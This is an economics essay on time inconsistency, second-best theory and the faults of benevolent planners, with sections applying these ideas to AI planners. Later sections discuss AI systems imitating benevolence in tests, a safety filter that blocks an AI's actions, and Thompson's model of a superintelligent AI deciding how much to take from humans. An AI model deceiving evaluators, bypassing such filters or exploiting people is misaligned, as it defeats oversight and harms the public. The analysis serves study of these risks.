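Refusing help may still benefit the Samaritan in the long run. Helping a person who works might be worth 4 a year to her, helping one who does not work 3, and refusing help to someone who then goes hungry 0. If a year of refusal would persuade him to work from then on, she would lose 3 that year and gain 1 in each later year, so she has to look more than three years ahead. If she were more compassionate and valued the year of refusal at −6, she would lose 9 and have to look more than nine years ahead. The more compassionate she is, the harder it is for her to carry out her threat, and so the harder it is for him to believe it.

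Buchanan thought that many people had lost the "strategic courage" to refuse. Sescon's *The conditional altruist and the Samaritan's dilemma* quotes his suggestion that we may be "simply too compassionate" for our own well-being. Buchanan urged people to help only those who make an effort, but he also looked to institutions, including constitutional rules that everyone had agreed to in advance.

One reply is that there is no dilemma. *Sado-Masochism in Buchanan's Samaritan's Dilemma. A Constitutional Perspective* finds that the outcome is Pareto-efficient when the Samaritan is altruistic enough. Even if so, a Pareto-efficient outcome can be a poor one. The levee is also Pareto-efficient if the town cannot charge for it, because the families would lose $4 million if they had never built. W is still $2 million lower than it could have been.

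Buchanan's argument also applies only to people who can affect whether they need help. A planner that bound itself not to rescue people from unforeseeable accidents would cause suffering without making those accidents less common.

### Whether better instruments would remove the problem

A town that could ban building in the meadows would not need to threaten the families with floods. Hillier and Malcomson (1984) generalize this point in *Dynamic Inconsistency, Rational Expectations, and Optimal Government Policy*. Economists had believed that a planner would keep to its plan if and only if it relied on lump-sum taxes. Hillier and Malcomson show that this fails when people differ, and conclude that inconsistency comes from a shortage of suitable policy instruments.

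The inflation example fits their view. The planner is tempted to surprise people with inflation only because employment is 2 points too low. If it could remove the tax on jobs that causes this, it would choose zero inflation without having to promise it, and the loss would be 0. If it lacks the instrument to remove the tax, commitment only reduces the loss to 2.

Tesfatsion (1986), in *Time Inconsistency of Benevolent Government Economies*, adds that if a planner can reach the first-best at the start, it will carry out its plan consistently. In Fischer's economy, for example, the planner can reach the first-best by using taxes that do not distort people's choices. Tesfatsion concentrates on how much information about the economy people have and use in making their plans, while Hillier and Malcomson focus on the government's control over prices. Tesfatsion leaves open how the two explanations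 fit together.

The argument about instruments is a good reason to look for a better instrument before binding the planner. But commitment is still necessary, because real governments cannot use the lump-sum taxes that would solve the problem in simple cases. A new instrument may also require commitment. For example, a ban on building in the meadows will not deter the families if they expect the council to grant exemptions.

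### Reputation as a partial substitute

A planner that will face the same choice many times has a reason to keep its word. In the inflation example, breaking a believed promise lowers this year's loss from 2 to 1. If people then distrust the planner for a year and expect 2% inflation, next year's loss will be 4 instead of 2. The planner will keep the promise if it gives next year's welfare at least half the weight of this year's. Robert Barro and David Gordon made a similar argument in 1983.

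Reputation is weakest when the planner expects to leave soon. In its final year it has no future trust to lose, so people will expect 2% whatever it promises. If everyone knows which year that is, keeping its promise the year before cannot win any trust either, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier year. Reputation may also fail when the temptation is unusually large. If a crisis left employment 6 points too low for one year, breaking the promise would gain 9 instead of 1.

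Even a patient planner may fail to gain a good reputation. If people expect 2% inflation every year regardless of what it does, its best choice is 2%, and their expectation comes true. The theory therefore allows both low and high inflation. Ireland (1998), in *Expectations, Credibility, and Time-Consistent Monetary Policy*, attributes this range of outcomes to the assumption that people have rational expectations, and proposes other assumptions under which a central bank can build credibility.

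### Whether an AI planner could keep its promises

An AI system might make more believable promises than a government because people could test it. Its owner could let savers run copies of the system through thousands of simulated crises and see whether it ever taxed their savings after promising not to, which nobody can do with a finance minister. The test would be useful only if the copies behaved like the system in charge and nobody altered that system later.

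Keeping a simple promise does not require much intelligence. A short program could raise pensions each year in line with prices, and it would never skip a rise to save money. Whether pensioners can rely on the program depends on who can change it. If a government can rewrite it overnight, they should trust it no more than they trust the government.

Alignment with the government would not solve this problem. An AI that does what a finance ministry wants will promise low taxes while the ministry wants investment, and then help to tax the factories once the ministry changes its mind. It could even make promises less credible, because it would not delay or leak a surprise tax as human officials might.

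Aligning an AI with society does not solve the time-inconsistency problem either. Berdoz and Wattenhofer's aligned AI always takes the actions that maximise expected social welfare from the current date onward. A planner that chooses afresh this way at every date is the kind Kydland and Prescott warned about, and in the inflation example it would lose 4. To reduce the loss to 2, its developers would have to build a system that kept its promises even when breaking them would raise welfare from that date onward.

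More frequent updating may not help. Kydland and Prescott simulated a government that estimated how firms invest, chose the tax credit that looked best, and repeated both steps after firms had responded. In one run, the economy improved for two rounds and then deteriorated until it was clearly worse off than if the government had left the credit unchanged. In another, the process never settled, and the swings in the economy grew with each round. The economies were invented, but an AI system that kept retraining on the results of its own policies would follow a similar procedure.

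An AI system could instead choose a rule once, taking the public's expectations into account, and follow it from then on. Kydland and Prescott recommended that economists compare rules in this way, and AI could make the comparison more thorough. The public would still need a reason to believe that the system, its owner and any successor system would keep to the rule.

### A fixed rule and a system that people can correct

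The most credible promise would come from a system that nobody could alter. But developers want people to be able to correct and shut down AI systems, and any mistake in an unchangeable rule would be permanent.

Locking in zero inflation would lower the loss in the example from 4 to 2 a year. If there is a probability q that the rule contains an error costing H a year, which people could otherwise have corrected, locking it in is worthwhile only if:

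> q × H < 2

q must be below 10% if an error would cost 20 a year, and below 1% if it would cost 200. People can have little confidence that a new kind of planner is that free of errors, so accepting some loss of credibility would usually be wiser.

A delay can avoid part of the conflict. Kydland and Prescott suggested that Congress could legislate policy rules that take effect only after two years. In the inflation example, if people set wages once a year, they would know about any change before agreeing on the wages it affected. The planner could no longer surprise them, so it would have no reason to raise inflation. It could still correct a mistake within two years. But a factory may last thirty years, so a two-year delay gives its owner much less protection against a new tax.

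People also cannot wait two years to stop an AI system that is doing harm. A government could therefore separate the promise from the system that carries it out. The town council could switch off its AI at any moment, while the tax rate stayed in law until a new law took effect. Investors would then rely on the legislature and the courts, and the AI would not have to resist correction to keep their trust.

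AI could still help with commitment by checking whether others keep their promises. Kydland and Prescott preferred simple rules because everyone can see when a policymaker breaks one. A system that could reliably determine whether a shock had occurred would let the public enforce a more flexible rule, cutting the average loss in the example with shocks from 10 to 6. Outsiders would need access to inspect the system and its data, because a government that controlled both could make an ordinary year look like an emergency.

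## What happens when only some of the assumptions hold

Reforms usually improve one of the planner's properties at a time. A law against bribery improves motives, a better census improves knowledge, and more inspectors improve capacity. Each reform would help if the other two assumptions held, but when they do not, it may achieve nothing or lower welfare.

### The theorem of the second best

In 1956 Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster stated the general result in *The General Theory of Second Best*. If an economy cannot meet one of the conditions for the first-best outcome, meeting the others is in general no longer desirable. They thought economists in apparently separate fields had kept rediscovering this theorem without recognising it.

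A little algebra shows why it holds. Let x and y be the distances of two policies from their first-best settings, and suppose that:

> loss = x² + y² + 2cxy

The number c, between −1 and 1, measures how much an error in one policy changes the effect of an error in the other. In the first-best, x and y are both zero. But if x is stuck at 10, the best choice of y is −10c, which is zero only when the policies do not interact. If c is ½, moving y from zero to −5 lowers the loss from 100 to 75.

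Suppose a monopolist makes cement at a cost of $20 a tonne, and each tonne does $30 of damage to the neighbours. When the firm makes q tonnes, the last tonne is worth 100 − q dollars to buyers. The best output is 50 tonnes, but the firm makes only 40 to keep its price up, so the town has too little cement despite the pollution. Charging the firm for the damage would cut output to 25 tonnes and raise the loss, compared with the best output, from $50 to about $313. If each tonne did $60 of damage, the best output would be 20 tonnes. Charging for the damage would then cut output from 40 tonnes to 10 and the loss from $200 to $50.

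Lipsey (2012), in *A Critique of Ng's Third-Best Theory*, stresses that the effect of any one policy change depends on its context. Under the theorem of the second best, first-best rules can still be right when something else has failed. *A Brief History of Second-Best Theory* contrasts Lipsey and Lancaster's work with that of Peter Diamond and James Mirrlees, who found that production should usually stay efficient even when the government has to use taxes that distort what people buy.

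*Second-Best Theory*, a survey of the theorem's first sixty years, explains that modern work traces distortions to limits on the government's policy instruments or to features of the economy such as limited government information. Limited instruments correspond to a failure of capacity, and limited information to a failure of omniscience. *The General Theory of Second Best Is More General Than You Think* points out that the mathematics does not depend on the subject being a market. It can therefore also apply to a planner's own properties.

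### A pollution tax with more than one fault

In the smoke example, emissions are 100 tonnes without a tax, and each dollar of tax that takes effect cuts them by one tonne. The best level is 50 tonnes, and the loss is the square of the distance from it. Suppose again that inspectors miss 40% of every factory's smoke, so only 60% of the tax takes effect.

A benevolent planner can use knowledge to make up for weak capacity. As before, if it knows about the missed smoke and the law allows it, the planner charges $83.30 a tonne and loses nothing.

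In step 2, better motives give a worse result. Suppose a planner does not know about the missed smoke and gives the damage five times its true weight, perhaps because its supporters all live beside the factories. It wants only 16.7 tonnes, so it also charges $83.30 and arrives at 50 tonnes by accident. A benevolent planner that also did not know about the missed smoke would charge $50, end up with 70 tonnes and lose 400.

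A benevolent but misinformed planner can do worse with more power. Suppose the planner believes the damage is four times as great as it is, and so charges $80. With full enforcement, emissions fall to 20 tonnes and the loss is 900. With 60% enforcement, the factories effectively pay $48 and emit 52 tonnes, and the loss is 4.

Better information can also do harm. If somebody told the planner in step 2 about the missed smoke, it would raise its tax to about $139 to get the 16.7 tonnes it wanted, and the loss would rise from zero to 1,111.

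These cases need two faults that push in opposite directions. Suppose a reform would leave emissions b tonnes from the best level, and the fault it removes currently shifts them by another a tonnes. The reform changes the loss from (a + b)² to b², so it does harm only if a and b have opposite signs and a is less than twice the size of b. In step 2, better motives would leave emissions 20 tonnes too high (b = 20), and the excessive concern about damage was lowering them by 20 (a = −20).

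The results also depend on the numbers. If more than 75% of the tax took effect, the benevolent planner in step 2 would do better than the one that counted the damage five times. In step 3, stronger enforcement helps until 62.5% of the tax takes effect, and even full enforcement is better than no enforcement, which would lose 2,500.

When two faults push the outcome in the same direction, correcting either one helps. A planner that counts half the damage and collects 60% of its tax allows 80 tonnes and causes a loss of 900. Correcting its motives alone, so that it counts all the damage, would cut the loss to 400, and full enforcement alone would cut it to 278. Correcting one fault also helps on average if that fault's effect averages zero and is unrelated to the other faults.

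Yew-Kwang Ng argued that, under quite general conditions, a government that knows little and can reach neither the first-best nor the second-best should meet first-best conditions one at a time. Lipsey disputes this. Ng's advice would work in the smoke example if the remaining faults were as likely to leave too little smoke as too much. But missed smoke always leaves too much, so a planner that expects to miss some should charge more than the textbook rate. In Rogoff's example, society deliberately introduces an offsetting error by appointing a central banker who dislikes inflation more than society does.

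### The eight combinations

The table below treats each assumption as either holding or failing. The last column covers the case where an AI system aligned with society takes over the decision with the same information and powers. "Aligned" here means only that the system tries to maximise W.

| Benevolence | Omniscience | Capacity | Example | What an aligned AI would change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
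| Holds | Holds | Holds | The textbook planner | Nothing |
| Holds | Holds | Fails | A council that knows the smoke tax should be $50 but may charge only $20 | Nothing, and the loss stays at 900 |
| Holds | Fails | Holds | A well-meaning director who runs a whole economy without market prices | Nothing, unless it also predicts better |
| Holds | Fails | Fails | A well-meaning new government that inherits few records and a weak tax office | Nothing at first |
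| Fails | Holds | Holds | A Leviathan government that charges factories almost all they save on each tonne | It would charge $50 a tonne, and the loss would fall from 2,500 to zero |
| Fails | Holds | Fails | Niskanen's street-cleaning bureau once the council knows its costs | Little, since the council already orders the right amount |
| Fails | Fails | Holds | A dictator whose frightened officials send him only good news | Better aims, but with full power behind any mistake |
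| Fails | Fails | Fails | A ruler who wants to enrich himself but can neither count nor tax people outside the capital | Better aims, with an uncertain effect |

Alignment is certain to help only where the planner's sole fault is bad motives and it has enough power for those motives to matter. The planner in step 2 had all three faults, and correcting its motives alone raised the loss from zero to 400. In the last four rows, an AI aligned only with its operator would not even supply better aims, because the operator's own aims are wrong.

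In practice people are benevolent to some degree, and making them somewhat more benevolent may not change policy. Leeson (2006), in *How much benevolence is benevolent enough?*, imagines two politicians who share control of policy. Each can make good policy or cater to special interests. A partly benevolent politician would most like both to make good policy. But if her colleague caters to special interests, she would rather do the same than be the only one to give up the rewards.

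Suppose she values good policy by both at 12, catering alone at 10, catering together at 5, and making good policy alone at 0. If p is the probability that her colleague makes good policy, she will do so only if:

> 12p > 10p + 5(1 − p)

This requires p to be above about 71%. Two politicians who trust each other less than that will both cater to special interests, just as two selfish ones would. Leeson doubts that such trust is common, because most voters don't follow politics closely enough to punish whoever breaks an agreement.

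Leeson's conclusion that benevolence is an "all-or-nothing" proposition seems too strong, because partly benevolent politicians succeed in his model if they trust each other enough. A single planner that counts 90% of the damage from smoke also loses only about 7. His result matters where several people must cooperate. If an AI system held one of the two offices and everybody knew it would make good policy whatever its colleague did, a partly benevolent colleague would make good policy too. If she only suspected that the system was benevolent, she might still take advantage of it.

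### Choosing rules for bad officials

Since it is hard to know which faults a future government will have, people could choose institutions that limit the harm it can do. Brennan and Buchanan defend this approach in *Modeling the Individual for Constitutional Analysis*, a chapter of *The Reason of Rules* (1985). They argue that anyone choosing a constitution should assume that officials are self-interested, even if many are not.

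Brennan and Buchanan compare this to hiring a builder. A customer who must pay in advance will look for a builder with a good reputation, but her lawyer will still write the contract as if the builder might be a rogue, because the contract is there for that case. They quote David Hume's advice that in designing a government "every man ought to be supposed a knave".

They also make a mathematical argument, illustrated with monopolists who may or may not exploit their power, which applies to the smoke example too. Suppose half of all governments choose the best level of 50 tonnes and half allow 70. The average level, 60 tonnes, would cause a loss of 100, but the actual losses are zero and 400, which average 200. Someone who judged the system by its average government would therefore underestimate the harm by half.

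This supports some pessimism, but not the assumption that every official is a knave. A government that always caused the average loss of 200 would allow about 64 tonnes, making it worse than the average government but better than the bad ones. An economist could also calculate the loss under each type of official and take the average, rather than assume a single type.

Rules also prevent good officials from doing useful things. Brennan and Buchanan accept this, giving the example of a balanced-budget rule that might stop a far-sighted government from steadying the economy. If a rule prevents 400 in losses under a bad government and causes 100 under a good one, it is worthwhile when more than a fifth of governments are bad, so the case for it depends partly on evidence about governments' motives.

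Brennan and Buchanan also expect bad behaviour to spread. In one of their examples, mildly altruistic people cooperate only if they expect 90% of the others to do so, because cooperating with a selfish person leaves them much worse off. Brennan and Buchanan expect power to attract people who would exploit it, too. If a government auctioned a monopoly, the highest bidder would probably be someone who planned to exploit it fully, and they think political office works in a similar way.

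In *Liberalism, Socialism, and Robust Political Economy*, Boettke and Leeson (2004) propose testing institutions against bad motives and poor knowledge together. A system is "robust" if it still works reasonably well when its assumptions fail, like a statistical test that gives roughly the right answer when the data violate its assumptions. Cowen, in *Robust Political Economy*, traces the idea to a parallel David Levy drew with Buchanan's work.

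By this test, Boettke and Leeson conclude that free markets are robust and socialism is not. Adam Smith argued that butchers and bakers serve their customers even if they care only about themselves, and Hayek argued that prices guide people who know little about the rest of the economy. Boettke and Leeson retell Mises's argument that socialism, by contrast, fails even with good planners. The director in this argument is wise and well-meaning, knows all the available technology, and has a complete list of workers and materials, but he still cannot plan rationally without market prices for those materials.

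Mises probably conceded too much knowledge to the director. Someone who had that knowledge and also knew everyone's preferences could in principle calculate the best plan, as Hayek accepted. Mises's argument is stronger if the director lacks some of these facts, as any real director would.

Boettke and Leeson's case for markets also has a gap. It draws on separate arguments about selfishness and ignorance, but a system that copes with each problem alone might not cope with both together. In Myerson and Satterthwaite's example, selfish traders could make every worthwhile trade if they knew each other's values, and honest traders could do so even without knowing them. Selfish traders with private information lose at least 16% of the possible gains. Boettke and Leeson also rely on secure property and enforceable contracts, which need a government with some capacity. Their test covers motives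 and knowledge but takes much of that capacity for granted.

Other critics question how the test defines the best and worst cases. *Robust Political Economy and the Question of Motivations* (2011) disputes that assuming benevolence gives socialism its best case. *Robust Against Whom?* (2018) argues that the approach may not protect people against particularly bad conduct, and reports a common complaint that its supporters build their classical liberal values into the answer. Pennington (2017) applies the approach to fairness as well as efficiency and still favours markets and private contracts. The approach can still help in judging an AI planner, but a fair test would have to subject the planner and its alternatives to the same failures of motive, knowledge and capacity.

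### Selecting good people

Buchanan thought politics could improve only through better rules. He wrote in 1989 that there was "no suggestion that improvement lies in the selection of morally superior agents," a passage Timothy Besley quotes in *Paying Politicians*. Besley disagrees. In *Principled Agents* (2006), he accepts much of the public choice criticism of government but argues that it is too pessimistic, because institutions can select politicians for both their motives and their competence.

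Besley's lecture on politicians' pay contains a model of how this could work. "Congruent" politicians want what voters want, while "dissonant" ones sometimes gain from choosing something else. Politicians can serve up to two terms, so a dissonant one may behave well in the first to win a second, when they no longer face re-election.

Suppose half of new politicians are congruent, and 60% of dissonant ones behave well in their first term. If voters re-elect everyone who behaved well and no one else, 62.5% of second-term politicians will be congruent, compared with 50% of new ones. Elections raise the share by removing some dissonant politicians, without changing anyone's motives.

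Higher pay could weaken this effect. If pay made office so valuable that every dissonant politician behaved well in the first term, policy in that term would improve. But voters could no longer tell the two types apart, and only half of second-term politicians would be congruent. Pay also affects who runs, and Besley cites work suggesting that the people least fit for office may have the strongest reasons to seek it.

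*Serving the Public Interest* models a similar problem, in which selfish candidates may imitate benevolent ones before an election. Selfish candidates have less reason to do this if the office carries little discretion. Selecting for benevolence and limiting power may therefore work better together than either does alone. Choosing an AI system by its behaviour in tests involves the same difficulty, because a system that isn't benevolent may imitate one that is.

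By 2009 Brennan had become less attached to Hume's advice and saw the desire for esteem as a powerful motive in politics. That year he asked whether it makes sense to select for competence before solving the problem of motives. Competence helps a politician achieve his aims, so more of it may be harmful if the aims are bad. The Leviathan government in the smoke example, for instance, became harmful only when it learned how much each tonne saved the factories.

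Competence can help even when motives are imperfect, though Brennan's concern is a good reason not to treat it as valuable in itself. Suppose a planner counts only 90% of the damage from smoke and is unsure how much it costs factories to cut it. Learning those costs would remove a loss of about 100 and leave one of about 7. For AI, getting the aims right before increasing capability matters more when the aims could be very bad, because a more capable system could do much more damage.

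### Policies that only avoid ruin

A planner needs a great deal of knowledge to find the best policy, so Berdoz and Wattenhofer propose a weaker goal in addition to their near-optimal policies. They call a policy "safe" if, with high probability, it takes only actions that leave society able to reach some minimum level of future welfare. A safe action may still be a poor one, as long as society can still reach that minimum afterward.

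One proposed method filters the choices of any other system, including one whose goals nobody understands. Before the system acts, the filter uses a world model to estimate the welfare that could follow each possible action. It blocks every action whose estimate is too low, with a safety margin that grows as the world model becomes less accurate. If it blocks every action, the system stops acting.

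The stopping point can come quickly. Suppose welfare in each period lies between 0 and 1, and welfare next period counts for 95% as much as welfare now, so the most anyone can achieve over all periods is 20. The minimum acceptable future is worth 5. If we ignore sampling error, the filter's requirement is:

| Worst error in the world model is like giving a fair coin | Estimated welfare an action must reach |
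|---|---|
| A 50% chance of heads | 5.8 |
| A 51% chance of heads | 13.8 |
| A 52% chance of heads | 21.8 |

With the least accurate of these models, no action can pass, because the requirement is higher than the maximum of 20. Berdoz and Wattenhofer acknowledge that a poor model will eventually make the safe policy useless. Stopping may also cause harm. If the system is responsible for the smoke tax and nobody takes over, the factories will go back to emitting 100 tonnes.

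The guarantee holds only if the welfare function is given, people's preferences don't change, and the system has a finite list of possible actions. Somebody must also know a reliable upper limit on the world model's error, and the system must be unable to bypass the filter. Finally, people must be able to judge the future states of society that the filter presents to them.

The guarantee also concerns expected welfare, so an action with a small chance of disaster can pass the filter if its other results are good enough. It also allows a small probability of failure at each decision. If that probability were 1% and the failures were independent, the chance of at least one failure in a hundred decisions would be 63%. A government that relied on the filter for long would need to set the limit on this probability very low.

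With the filter, the system that proposes actions does not need to be benevolent, but the people who build and control the filter need good motives. The builders must choose the welfare function, the minimum and the world model honestly.

### Restraint without benevolence

A powerful planner might also treat people tolerably because it profits from them. In *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, Thompson (2026) models an AI that gives no weight to human welfare and wants resources such as zinc to make paperclips, and asks when it would refrain from taking everything.

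If people can punish theft without losing too much themselves, the AI trades with them. If it is too strong to punish but people can move to a rival AI's territory, it takes less so that they will stay. If they cannot leave, it may still tax them instead of taking everything, because people who lose everything have little reason to produce more.

Let S be what the AI gets in the first period by taking everything, and s what it gets in each later period once people produce less. Let T be what it gets each period from a moderate tax, and let d be the weight it gives to the next period relative to this one. It will choose the tax if:

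> d(S − s) ≥ S − T

If S is 100, T is 40 and s is 10, the AI will tax people when d is at least two-thirds. Thompson expects an AI to be patient because it can make backups of itself and has no natural lifespan. Some researchers propose designing AI systems to care only about the near future, to make them less likely to seek power or resist shutdown. Thompson warns that this could backfire by making a powerful system more willing to plunder.

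In Thompson's last case, the AI has only one chance to take anything. People could then produce just enough to live on unless it paid them in advance. A sufficiently patient AI would pay, because otherwise there would be little to steal. This works only if people can refuse to produce a surplus. Thompson admits that the model with taxes could describe slavery, in which the AI kept people healthy because healthy people produced more.

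According to Thompson, the worst outcome requires people to have no credible sanctions and no means of escape, and the AI to be impatient. But his conclusion also depends on the AI gaining enough from human output. If it could replace people with machines and get 50 in each later period instead of 10, the condition would require d to be at least 1.2, which no degree of patience could satisfy, because the AI would gain from taking everything both now and later.

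Thompson replies in part that people may have a comparative advantage. Even an AI that was better at everything might leave mining to people and use its own computing power for harder work. Both sides could then gain from trade, but people might still produce less than the AI could get by using their land and energy itself. The AI also has to know how much it can take before production falls. A patient AI that overestimated this amount could ruin people by mistake.

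Thompson separately considers an AI that does not need human output. It would have no reason to preserve people as a source of income, and it might harm them through pollution or other side effects. He suggests that people could pay it to do less damage if the cost of agreeing on terms and enforcing them was low enough. Since the AI may be too strong for any court to control, enforcement would probably depend on people supplying something it did not want to lose.
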